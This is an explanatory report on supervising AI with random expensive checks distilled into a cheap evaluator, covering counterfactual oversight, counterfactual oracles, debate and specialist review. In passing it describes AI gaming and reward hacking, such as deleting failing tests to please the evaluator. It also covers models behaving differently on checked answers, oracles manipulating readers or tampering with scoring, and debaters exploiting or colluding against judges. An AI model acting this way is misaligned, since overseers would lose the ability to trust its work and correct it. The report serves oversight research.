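# Spot-Checking Cheap AI Answers with Occasional Expensive Oversight

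## What spot-checking an AI's answers means and why it is proposed

Spot-checking is a way to supervise AI systems that produce more answers than anyone can examine. Developers run a thorough, expensive check on a small random share of the answers and use the results to train a cheap automatic judge. The judge scores every answer, and the AI system learns from those scores. The method belongs to scalable oversight, a branch of AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems with limited human attention when their output is very large or very hard to judge.

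Suppose a company runs an AI that writes 100,000 code changes a month. Scoring a change automatically costs $1, and having a specialist review it costs $100. Reviewing every change would cost $10 million a month, but the company has only $100,000 for reviews. That is enough for 1,000 of them, so each change has a 1% chance of being reviewed.

The figures are invented but plausible. By mid-2026 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was producing 2.6 million public code changes a week on the hosting site GitHub, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) report a similar price gap in *Features as Rewards*, where they trained a language model to retract or correct its own false claims. They estimated that using a strong model with web search as the grader would have cost about $344,064 over the first 300 steps of training.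 A cheap imitation of that grader cost them roughly $3,818, about a ninetieth as much.

### How the loop works

The model that writes the code changes is the fast policy. In machine learning, a policy is whatever turns a situation into an action, and this one is fast because it answers without waiting for a specialist. The specialist's review is the costly check. In other designs, the costly check is a debate between AI systems before a judge, or a wait of several months to see how an answer turned out.

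In each round, the fast policy first produces its answers, and then some of them are randomly selected for the specialist to check. This order comes from an older proposal called counterfactual oversight. The probability that any given answer is checked is the sampling rate, p, which is 0.01 in the example. The specialist examines each selected change and returns a verdict, which may be a score, a label such as "safe to merge" or a written judgement.

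The next step is to train another model, the cheap evaluator, on pairs of answers and verdicts until it can predict the specialist's verdict from an answer alone. Researchers call this kind of step distillation, in which a cheap model learns to reproduce the output of an expensive process. The evaluator is a reward model, which is a model that predicts how good an answer is. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the general plan, which is to learn a reward function from the user's feedback and then train a policy to score well on it.

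That last part uses reinforcement learning. The policy attempts a task, usually many times, and each attempt gets a numerical score, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy's internal parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Nobody has to write out a correct answer, but training requires a great many scores. The cheap evaluator supplies a reward for all 100,000 changes, including the 99,000 that no specialist saw.

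Then the round starts again, because the retrained policy writes different code and the old verdicts describe its work less and less well. If training continues too long without fresh verdicts, the evaluator's scores keep rising while the verdicts reviewers would give get worse, which is called over-optimisation. Drawing and reviewing new samples brings the evaluator up to date.

Much of this is ordinary practice. For years, developers have trained reward models on human preferences and then trained language models against them. Spot-checking adds a much more expensive source of judgement, which developers consult rarely and at random throughout training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested a broadly similar loop on two tasks, writing short stories and planning AI safety experiments, with a strong language model standing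 in for the human expert. Training directly on the expert's grades used on the order of 100,000 grades. The researchers then collected grades only at intervals and trained a weaker model to imitate the expert. With up to 20 times fewer grades, the story-writing model achieved about 80% of the improvement from direct training. The experiment-planning model achieved the full improvement with 10 times fewer.

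Those are large savings, but at 1,000 reviews a month, the company in the example would still need several months to collect as many verdicts as the runs that used fewer. Human specialists may also be harder to imitate than a single language model, because they may disagree more with one another and with their own earlier verdicts.

### Sampling rate, distillation error and gaming

The designer of such a loop has to choose a sampling rate, p, that balances cost against how much the cheap evaluator can learn from the verdicts. Raising p from 1% to 5% would give the company 5,000 verdicts a month instead of 1,000, at a total cost of $500,000 a month.

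Distillation error is the gap between the score the costly check would give an answer and the score the cheap evaluator gives it. If a specialist would give a change 4 out of 10 and the evaluator gives it 9, the error is five points. More specialist verdicts usually narrow the gap. The company could get more verdicts from the same budget by shortening each review, but the evaluator would then learn to closely imitate hasty reviews.

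Gaming means producing answers that the cheap evaluator rewards but a specialist would mark down. Suppose that specialists tend to approve changes whose tests all pass, and that the evaluator has learned this pattern and little else. A policy that deletes the failing tests will then score well. This requires no intent, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a high score. Training harder on the cheap scores improves the policy more where the evaluator is right, but it also amplifies the evaluator's mistakes. A small average distillation error is weak reassurance, because training shifts the policy towards answers that the evaluator overrates, and a specialist sees only one in a hundred of them.

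### The 2016 problem statement

The problem predates today's language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists scalable oversight as one of five research problems concerning accidents in machine learning. In this problem, a designer knows the right objective, or can at least evaluate it by consulting a human, but cannot practically do so often. The system may then extrapolate badly from the few cases it has seen. The research problem is how to get safe behaviour from "limited access to the true objective function", where the objective function is the rule or procedure for judging how good an outcome is.

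Amodei and colleagues use the running example of a robot that cleans offices. The designer wants to maximise how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. Such an inspection takes too long to repeat for every training example, so the designer relies on quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained only on visible dirt can do well by hiding the mess under the rug. They argued that if the robot's real reward comes from occasional thorough inspections, hiding the mess gains it nothing and makes visible dirt less useful for predicting that reward. This assumes that the inspections would find the hidden mess.

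"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed studying this problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but is judged on all of them. Throwing away the unrewarded attempts would make learning very slow. The paper suggested training a model to predict the missing rewards, with some allowance for its lower reliability, and the cheap evaluator comes directly from that idea. It also suggested an easy first experiment on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The experiment would reveal the reward on a random 10% of attempts and test whether the system still learns nearly as fast as it does with all of them.

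Scalable oversight has since acquired a wider meaning. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of the behaviour being evaluated as separate difficulties. Spot-checking addresses the cost. It assumes that an expensive check is available and that its answers are right, or nearly right.

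### Why cost may be the usual difficulty

How much spot-checking can contribute depends on whether the more common difficulty is that an AI takes too many actions for humans to study, or that its actions have subtle properties no human could grasp. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, thought the first case was more central and argued that discussion had wrongly concentrated on the second. In the first case, a human could eventually understand any one action after long enough study, but could not study them all. On this view, the purpose of oversight techniques is to get better judgement from each hour of human time.

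An example in the discussion beneath his post is again a code change. Someone asks an AI to fix a bug, and it writes code, runs tests and submits the result. The reviewer has to rate the change and check whether it does harm, such as by opening a security hole. To do this, the reviewer must understand the relevant part of the program, the tests the AI added and the purpose of the change. The reviewer needs to know how good this fix is, but not what the best possible fix would be. A competent engineer can do this review, but it takes time.

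Shlegeris gave two reasons for expecting the case where oversight is possible but costly to matter most. First, a developer must oversee many actions, so the budget for each will be far smaller than the budget of the whole project. Second, he expected much of the risk from AI to come from early powerful systems not far above human ability. He thought it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would escape detection if the entire project's money went into examining it, but quite plausible that it would escape a routine review. He granted that the distinction between costly and impossible oversight disappears for actions so subtle that no affordable sum would expose them.

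He conjectured from this that if larger models learn more from each reward, the best training strategy may be to collect "many fewer and much more expensive labels" than developers use now. A label is the output of the oversight process, which this report calls a verdict. He offered this as a possibility that people neglect, and asked for research on how the trade-off between label quality and quantity changes with model size. The savings that Ye and Benton measured, in work that cites his post, make the strategy look practical. But they tested only two tasks, with at most two runs per method, so their results don't establish how the strategy scales.

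Recent evidence from software development supports his view of where the strain lies. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output of code changes with AI. Output roughly doubled, and so did the load on each reviewer. Within months, automated review covered more changes than human review, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring, although the company could only reverse changes for faults that somebody noticed. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, conclude that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.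 They also know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

The obvious alternative is to leave all the checking to an automatic reviewer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and that an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service. That is useful for an inexpensive check, but the other two thirds would have to be found some other way. Among the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), those who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up.

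### Too few verdicts, or verdicts too late

Shlegeris pointed out that an oversight process of a given quality can still fail if its throughput is so low that the budget covers too few verdicts, or its latency is so high that the verdicts arrive too late. An AI agent may sit idle while a risky action is reviewed, and training that updates a model continuously works worse when the labels are delayed.

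Spot-checking mainly addresses low throughput, because the cheap evaluator extends a few expensive verdicts to many answers. Unchecked answers are not delayed, but each check still takes as long as before. If the company's expensive check were to wait six months and see whether a change had caused an outage, sampling fewer changes would not shorten that wait. By the time the verdict arrived, training would have long since altered the policy that made the change.

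### How expensive the check may be

According to Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 paper, if the overseer is ten times as expensive to run as the policy, developers must consult it less than a tenth as often as they run the policy. This keeps spending on checks below spending on answers. If producing an answer costs c and checking it costs k times as much, then checking at a sampling rate p adds an average of p × k × c per answer, which is less than c when p is below 1/k.

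In the code example, suppose that writing one change costs $5 of computing. A $100 review is then 20 times as expensive, so the rule allows any sampling rate below 5%. At the company's 1% rate, reviews add an average of $1 to each change, or 20% to the cost of writing it. Christiano remarked that even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning altogether, depending on how well reinforcement learning works.

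The rule sets a maximum for p, based on how much checking a developer can afford, but no minimum. The number of verdicts the cheap evaluator needs depends on how hard the specialist's judgement is to predict. A loop is workable only if the developer can afford at least that many verdicts.

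## Why the checked answers must be chosen at random, after they are given

A developer who can afford to review only 1,000 of 100,000 changes a month has to decide which ones to review. The choice matters because the reviewed changes have to be representative of the 99,000 that nobody reviews. Paul Christiano's solution, counterfactual oversight, is to choose them at random, and only after the AI has produced its answers.

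### A human in the counterfactual loop

Christiano described the starting idea in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on the website Arbital. He had in mind systems that trade assets or operate heavy machinery. A human can control such a system by giving every instruction, or by watching it and overriding bad decisions, but both take a lot of human time. Under his proposal, the system consults a human very rarely and always does what it predicts the human would tell it to do.

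For every decision that needs human feedback, the system flips a biased coin, which lands heads with a small probability (0.001% in his example). It gives a human the relevant context and asks for feedback only if the coin lands heads, and the feedback may arrive long after the decision. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what feedback the human would give if it had landed heads, and acts on that prediction. A system that made a million such decisions would consult the human about ten times.

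The human can therefore spend hours on a decision that the machine made in seconds, and one person can oversee many machines. But a consultation, which is meant to improve later predictions, may come too late to stop a bad decision.

Christiano gave two reasons for keeping the probability of a check above zero. The first is that an overseer who steps in once a century may have forgotten the job. Christiano thought this a weak constraint, because one person could review a few decisions a day from a warehouse of thousands of machines. The second is that the predictor needs examples to learn from. A weak predictor may need regular consultations, but a capable one may need very few examples. For instance, someone who has heard a colleague say "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict what the colleague would think of a plan that involves dropping them.

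### Drawing the training data from live work

In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano compared this idea with the usual way of training models, in which developers collect and label a set of examples, train a system on them, and then deploy it. With counterfactual oversight, developers instead label a random subset of the cases the system meets in use and continue training it on those labels. Any case may become training data, and the random selection happens only after the system has answered.

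Randomly checking current answers avoids two weaknesses of a fixed training set. One is drift, in which the work changes and the old examples become less relevant. If the company trained its cheap evaluator only on last year's changes, the training set would have no examples of a payments library that engineers adopted this spring. The other is spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, if last year's longest descriptions came from an unusually careful team, the evaluator might learn to reward long descriptions. The fast policy would then learn to write long descriptions for bad code, and last year's examples wouldn't correct the error. A random 1% of this month's changes includes the new library and the padded descriptions in the same proportions, on average, as the month's whole output.

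Christiano gave a more formal version of this contrast in Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*. A batch guarantee for a predictor covers new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the training cases, and after deployment they usually don't. An online guarantee covers any sequence of cases and limits the predictor's regret, which is the gap between its total score and that of the best fixed predictor in some comparison group. Online guarantees normally depend on the predictor getting feedback on every case. With spot-checking it gets feedback on 1% of them, so a further argument is needed to connect the checked answers to the rest.

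### The independence argument

There are T answers, numbered from 1 to T. For each answer, let x be 1 if the costly check would mark it as a mistake and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 if the draw selects it for checking and 0 otherwise. The argument works only if the draw selects each answer with probability p, regardless of what the answer is and of everything that happened before it. Being selected must also not affect the verdict. E stands for expected value, or long-run average.

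1. Selection is independent of the answer, so a checked answer is as likely to be a mistake as an unchecked one: E(x given c = 1) = E(x given c = 0) = E(x).
2. A checked mistake requires both a mistake and a selection, so its probability is p × E(x).
3. Adding this up over all T answers, the expected number of checked mistakes is p times the expected number of all mistakes.
4. If the learner makes at most M mistakes on checked answers, the expected total is therefore at most M/p.

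With M at 50 and p at 1%, the limit is 5,000 mistakes, of which specialists would see about 50. This limit holds even if the fast policy keeps changing, because each draw is independent of all earlier answers and verdicts. However, the 50 must be a limit that holds for the learner in general, rather than a count from one month. If specialists found 50 mistakes in a month's sample, the true total would probably be between 3,600 and 6,400.

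The same reasoning applies to distillation error, provided that the developer records the cheap evaluator's score before training it on the verdict. After that training, the evaluator has been trained on the right scores for the checked answers, so its accuracy on them will overstate its accuracy on the others.

A limit such as M can come from the theory of online learning. Helmbold and Panizza (1997), in *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*, studied a learner that answers a series of yes-or-no questions with advice from N "experts", one of whom is always right. The learner follows the majority of the experts it has not yet caught in an error. When those experts disagree, it asks for the correct label with probability p, after making its prediction. Each time it is wrong and also asks, it can discard at least half of the remaining experts, so this can happen at most log₂ N times. With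 1,024 experts, that is ten checked mistakes, so at p = 1% the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes in expectation. Helmbold and Panizza don't count mistakes on questions where the learner asked for the label, which lowers their figure to 990.

They also showed that a learner with few labels must make some extra mistakes. If a learner of this kind asks for L labels on average over T questions, and L is at most a third of N, an adversary can force it to make at least 2T/(9L) mistakes. For 100,000 questions and 1,000 labels, the adversary divides the questions into 3,000 stretches of about 33. In each stretch a different expert disagrees with all the others, and the adversary has secretly picked one of these dissenters at random to be right. The learner has at most a one-in-three chance of asking for a label during that expert's stretch. Otherwise it follows the majority through about 33 wrong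 answers, so it makes at least 22 mistakes on average. Halving the number of labels doubles this minimum, so at least some of the increase in the M/p bound when checks are rarer is unavoidable and not just the result of a loose proof.

### Why the draw must be unpredictable

The proof fails if the learner can tell which answers will be checked. Suppose the company reviews every hundredth change and the fast policy can see the numbering. Training could produce a policy that makes mistakes in 1% of the changes due for review and 20% of the rest. Specialists would find about 10 mistakes in 1,000 reviews. Dividing by p would give an estimate of 1,000 mistakes for the month, but the real number would be about 19,800.

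For example, some air pollution monitors under the US Clean Air Act took readings on a fixed schedule, once every six days. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data and found that the air in monitored areas was significantly worse on the days without readings. Polluters were cutting emissions briefly on monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts. Even accurate readings could therefore understate pollution on the other five days.

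The people in Zou's study had a reason to respond to the schedule. An AI system could develop a similar pattern without any plan to deceive, because training rewards good work only on the answers that reviewers judge. If specialists review only changes submitted during office hours, training won't correct the policy's habits on changes submitted at night. A model that can detect testing can cause the same problem even if the schedule is secret. Drawing the sample after the answers are given removes one source of clues, because the selection doesn't exist yet when the policy answers. Reviewers can still bias the sample later, for instance by skipping the selected changes that look most tedious.

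Some alternatives deliberately don't choose the checked answers at random. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* proposes asking a human only when predictors with good records disagree. This directs human time to the doubtful cases, but the checked cases then don't represent the rest.

Christiano himself expected the strict version of counterfactual oversight to be "overkill" in most cases. He would have been surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose their training cases. Developers can usually watch for drift and spurious correlations and deal with them in whatever way is cheapest. He valued the strict version mainly for thinking about extremely capable systems, because he found it reassuring that a fairly cheap method could be almost perfectly robust. For the company in the example, the random draw costs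 practically nothing, and the main expense is keeping specialists available for as long as the AI is in use.

### Counterfactual oracles

A related design deals with self-fulfilling answers. In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. If a trusted oracle predicts that a company will collapse, investors may sell and customers may leave, and the company may collapse because of the prediction. An oracle rewarded for accuracy could learn to give such answers.

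Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed rewarding an oracle only for answers that nobody reads. With a small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores the prediction once the real outcome is known. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and is switched off before anyone reads its answer. It therefore gains nothing from influencing its readers, even by persuading them to release it from confinement.

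The score comes from a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest expected reward for reporting one's true expectation. A common example is minus the squared error. The reward is I × S(F, o), where S is the scoring rule, F is the quantity to predict, o is the oracle's output, and I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The best output is then the expected value of F given E, where E now stands for the erasure. Nobody reads o during an erasure, so o cannot affect F, and the oracle predicts what would happen if its prediction stayed secret.

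Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When its prediction was erased, a company earned a fixed profit. When the prediction was published, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero on the erased predictions but not on the published ones. If a company's fixed profit was 6, publishing a prediction of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. Publishing a prediction of 10.5 would have made that prediction exactly true, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5, but the design gives the network no reward for such self-fulfilling answers.

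Ordinary spot-checking selects answers in the same way, but a specialist then reads and judges the selected code change, and the company can still use it. An erased prediction never reaches its users, and it is scored against later events. The random draw doesn't affect the oracle's answer, but it does affect the outcome, because people act on published predictions. Unlike in ordinary spot-checking, accuracy on erased answers therefore doesn't carry over to published ones. This limitation is the tradeoff for removing the incentive to manipulate. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning.

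The design works only for questions that an automatic system can score. To learn whether a medical treatment works, someone must test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. No one may respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle could anticipate this, and its prediction would then account for people reading the second oracle's answer.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* translates the design into ordinary machine learning terms. An erasure means that the random draw has picked a case for training, and the label must come from a process that the oracle's output cannot influence. One commenter there pointed out that several groups might each build such an oracle and make separate draws. While one group's answer stays hidden, the others' answers are public, so the oracles could learn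 from outcomes they had jointly shaped. Another objected that a capable oracle might find a way to tamper with the scoring system, since it is a physical machine.

### Averages, late verdicts and wrong verdicts

The M/p bound limits the number of mistakes but not where they fall. All 5,000 could be in the code that handles payments. Christiano's essay on online guarantees describes an extreme case in which a predictor is far better than humans at some trivial detail. Its gains on that detail offset completely wrong answers on important decisions. If important decisions are rare enough, it can get every one of them wrong and still match a human's average. Christiano thought this behaviour very unnatural and suggested ruling it out by requiring the predictor to do as well as simple modifications of itself, such as a team that uses human judgement for important decisions, but he found this solution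 unsatisfying.

Delay also weakens the guarantee, because the limit M normally assumes that the learner receives each verdict before it answers again. The company's AI writes about 3,300 changes a day, so if reviews take three days, it writes about 10,000 changes before it can learn from a mistake. Sampling adds a further wait, because a specialist would see a new fault that affects one change in 100 only once in every 10,000 changes, on average.

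*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on continued training to stop the error rate of a hypothetical AI system that does research from drifting after deployment. The plan evaluates every answer and action by debate, not just a sample, and retrains the system at regular intervals. With a perfect training objective, the system's total shortfall against a well-behaved one would be at most proportional to ρ × k × √T, where ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, k is the delay before retraining and T is the number of decisions. The plan is meant for a low-stakes setting, in which no short run of answers can do irreparable harm.

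Christiano acknowledged in Arbital's *Synthesizing training data* that counterfactual oversight needs an overseer who remains available, and frequent checks if the system is to adapt quickly. He sketched a way around the first problem in which one model would invent examples of the coming day's cases, a second would try to tell them from real ones, and humans would label the convincing examples in advance. He called the scheme "not very good", but took it as a sign that the difficulty was practical, not fundamental.

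Random selection also doesn't make the verdicts correct. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by human judges to cancel out over training, but not systematic ones, such as those from shared biases. They consider good human judgement one of the hardest parts of their plan to secure. An answer may also influence its own verdict, for example if a specialist skips a test because of a confident comment in the code. A counterfactual oracle avoids this because its label is produced without access to the answer, but a code reviewer has to read the code. If specialists miss a certain kind of security hole nine times out of ten, they will miss it at the same rate whether they review a random sample or every change.

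## What the costly check consists of: debate, expert review and long verification

The random draw determines which answers get the costly check, but the quality of the check limits what the fast policy can learn from them. The main candidates are a debate between AI models, a review by a human specialist, and a test that takes weeks or months. They differ in price, speed, and the kinds of mistakes they miss.

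### Debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, two AI models argue before a judge who knows less than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the rules in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Both models see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks as the winner the model that gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. For a code change, one model might argue that it is safe to merge and the other that it isn't.

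Irving and his co-authors illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle, so the judge doesn't have to compare every destination. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his co-authors thought that only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting.

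Their own experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With randomly chosen pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. Part of that gain may come from the judge having to choose between two digits instead of ten.

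Irving and colleagues also proposed something close to spot-checking. They thought people might not have time to judge every debate, so they suggested training a model to predict the human judge's decisions and letting it decide most debates. After training, the debaters could answer questions without debating.

In theory, the judge has to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted the bits a judge must inspect. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with S elementary steps, the judge needs at most log₂ S + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million steps. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has a similar aim and treats human judgement as a black box to be used as rarely as possible.

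This saving disappears if the honest debater cannot find the wrong step. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people, mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics questions, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They found that a debater defending a wrong answer could build a long, complicated argument to which the honest side had no short reply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 plausible steps and one is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step to attack, and a guess would be right one time in a thousand.

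### How often debate judges are right

In the most recent large test with human judges, debate helped, but only to a limited extent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge read at most 600 words of debate.

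Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The starting figure is below chance because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve. Panels of judges with weighted votes did best, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The test was deliberately hard, but a developer who used such verdicts as training labels would get labels that were wrong at least a third of the time.

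AI judges are cheaper, but Carro and colleagues got mixed results with them. In tests without implanted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle with a known answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

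In the successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This is useful for training because accepting bad work rewards the policy for producing it. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique may provide most of the benefit at a lower cost. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can run the same test before paying for debates by comparing the critic with the judge on answers already known to be right or wrong.

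Debaters can also learn to exploit the judge during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. In early runs, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every case because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

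A wider gap in ability between judge and debaters also makes oversight less reliable. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in Elo points, the units of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead gives the stronger player about a 91% chance of winning. They modelled a chain of oversight in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. For overseeing a model 400 points above the first supervisor, they estimated that every link in the chain would succeed 51.7% of the time with debate, but only 10.0% of the time when the task was to spot deliberately planted flaws in code. The chance of success fell further for stronger systems.

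In most of their debate tests, more capable models were better judges, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judges. These results are encouraging, but the tests assumed that the two debaters really opposed each other. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Sampling the judgements inside one answer

Debate also assumes that one of the two models argues for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption for some tasks by applying random checks within a single answer. In one example, a model reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company broke. Fully checking the report could take thousands of small human judgements, such as whether a particular payment was a bribe.

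Their method works roughly as follows:

1. The model, which they call the prover, carries out the whole task and fixes a complete record of it, including its own claimed answer to every small judgement.
2. The verifier reads a few places in an encoded copy of the record. This is enough to test whether the claimed judgements really lead to the reported result.
3. The verifier draws a random sample of the judgements and asks a human for the true answer to each.
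4. If any claimed answer differs from the human's, the verifier rejects the result.

This works if the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of its judgements are wrong. A false result then requires more than a fraction ε of the judgements to be false, so each random draw has a chance greater than ε of finding a false one. The chance that t draws find none is below (1 − ε)^t, which is about 1% for 44 draws when ε is 10%. To keep that chance at a given level, the number of draws must grow in proportion to 1/ε, however long the computation is.

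The prover must not be able to adapt its answers to what the verifier has already asked. A company under audit might do this by rewriting its accounts after learning which invoices the auditor wants to see. When the prover is a model, the verifier can prevent this because it controls the machine that runs the model. It saves the model's state once the record is fixed and restores that state before each question, so the model has no memory of earlier questions. This is called rewinding, and it fails if the model can save information in storage that the verifier doesn't also restore.

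The team tested the method using the six-pixel digit classifier from the 2018 debate experiment in place of the human. Each computation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and checked whether most of its guesses were a particular digit. The largest used 2²⁶ views, or about 67 million. Across all sizes, the verifier queried the classifier a median of about 76 times, and its chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. At the largest size it made 80 queries, about 840,000 times fewer than running the computation directly. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct computation.

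Guan and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. They selected 50 images on which the vote was not close, and they point out that anyone could estimate a majority vote without a prover by sampling about as many views. The method becomes necessary when a task involves further processing of the judgements or when later questions depend on earlier answers, but they didn't test such tasks.

Many of the answers a developer most wants to check are not robust, meaning that a single wrong judgement can flip the result. For example, whether a code change is free of security holes can depend on one judgement about one line. In such cases the verifier has to check essentially all the judgements. The theory also assumes that a human always gives the same reply to the same question, but real specialists sometimes change their minds.

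### Review by a specialist

In an expert review, a specialist gets the answer and whatever is needed to judge it, such as the surrounding program or a patient's records. If the verdict includes written comments, a policy can also learn from them directly. The main requirement is the specialist's time, and there is a constant temptation to spend less of it. Bodkin and colleagues studied code review in open-source AI projects and found that by June 2026, changes with signs of AI use received about 36% as many reviewer comments per thousand lines as changes in general had in early 2024. A company that counts completed reviews could easily miss such a decline.

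Specialists also know only their own field. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to use such partial verdicts to measure an AI's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. For each question, they pick one option at random and ask the specialist responsible for it whether it is correct. A "no" rules out that option. If there are K options and the AI avoids the ruled-out option a fraction q of the time, its accuracy is (K − 1)q − (K − 2). With four options and q at 93%, the AI's accuracy is 79%.

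Partial verdicts carry less information, so a developer needs more of them. Matching the precision of one full verdict takes 1 + (K − 2)/A partial ones, where K is the number of answer options and A is the AI's accuracy. At 80% accuracy, that is 3.5 partial verdicts for four options and 11 for ten. The method estimates a system's overall accuracy but does not show whether an individual answer is right.

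Even specialists in the same field disagree. Suppose two reviewers are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and make their errors independently. They will disagree on 32% of the questions and be right on 94% of those where they agree, so a second review catches many errors but doubles the work. But reviewers with the same training tend to share blind spots, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

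A more troubling source of error is the AI's answer, which can pull the reviewer towards it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy in steps, from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

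The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. On average they resisted some of the bad advice, since following all of it would have made every answer in the last block wrong. But only six of the 48 reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said they had noticed a change when asked directly. In the last block, the sound and its visual display came from different recordings, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

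Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. This didn't help, though researchers often suggest it as a remedy. In the last block, this group scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The accuracy of the group's initial answers didn't decline significantly over the experiment, but their revisions made their answers less accurate. For spot-checking, this suggests recording the reviewer's first judgement as final. That is possible for heart sounds, which a physician can assess without the AI's opinion. A code reviewer has to see the AI's code, but the company could hide the AI's description of it.

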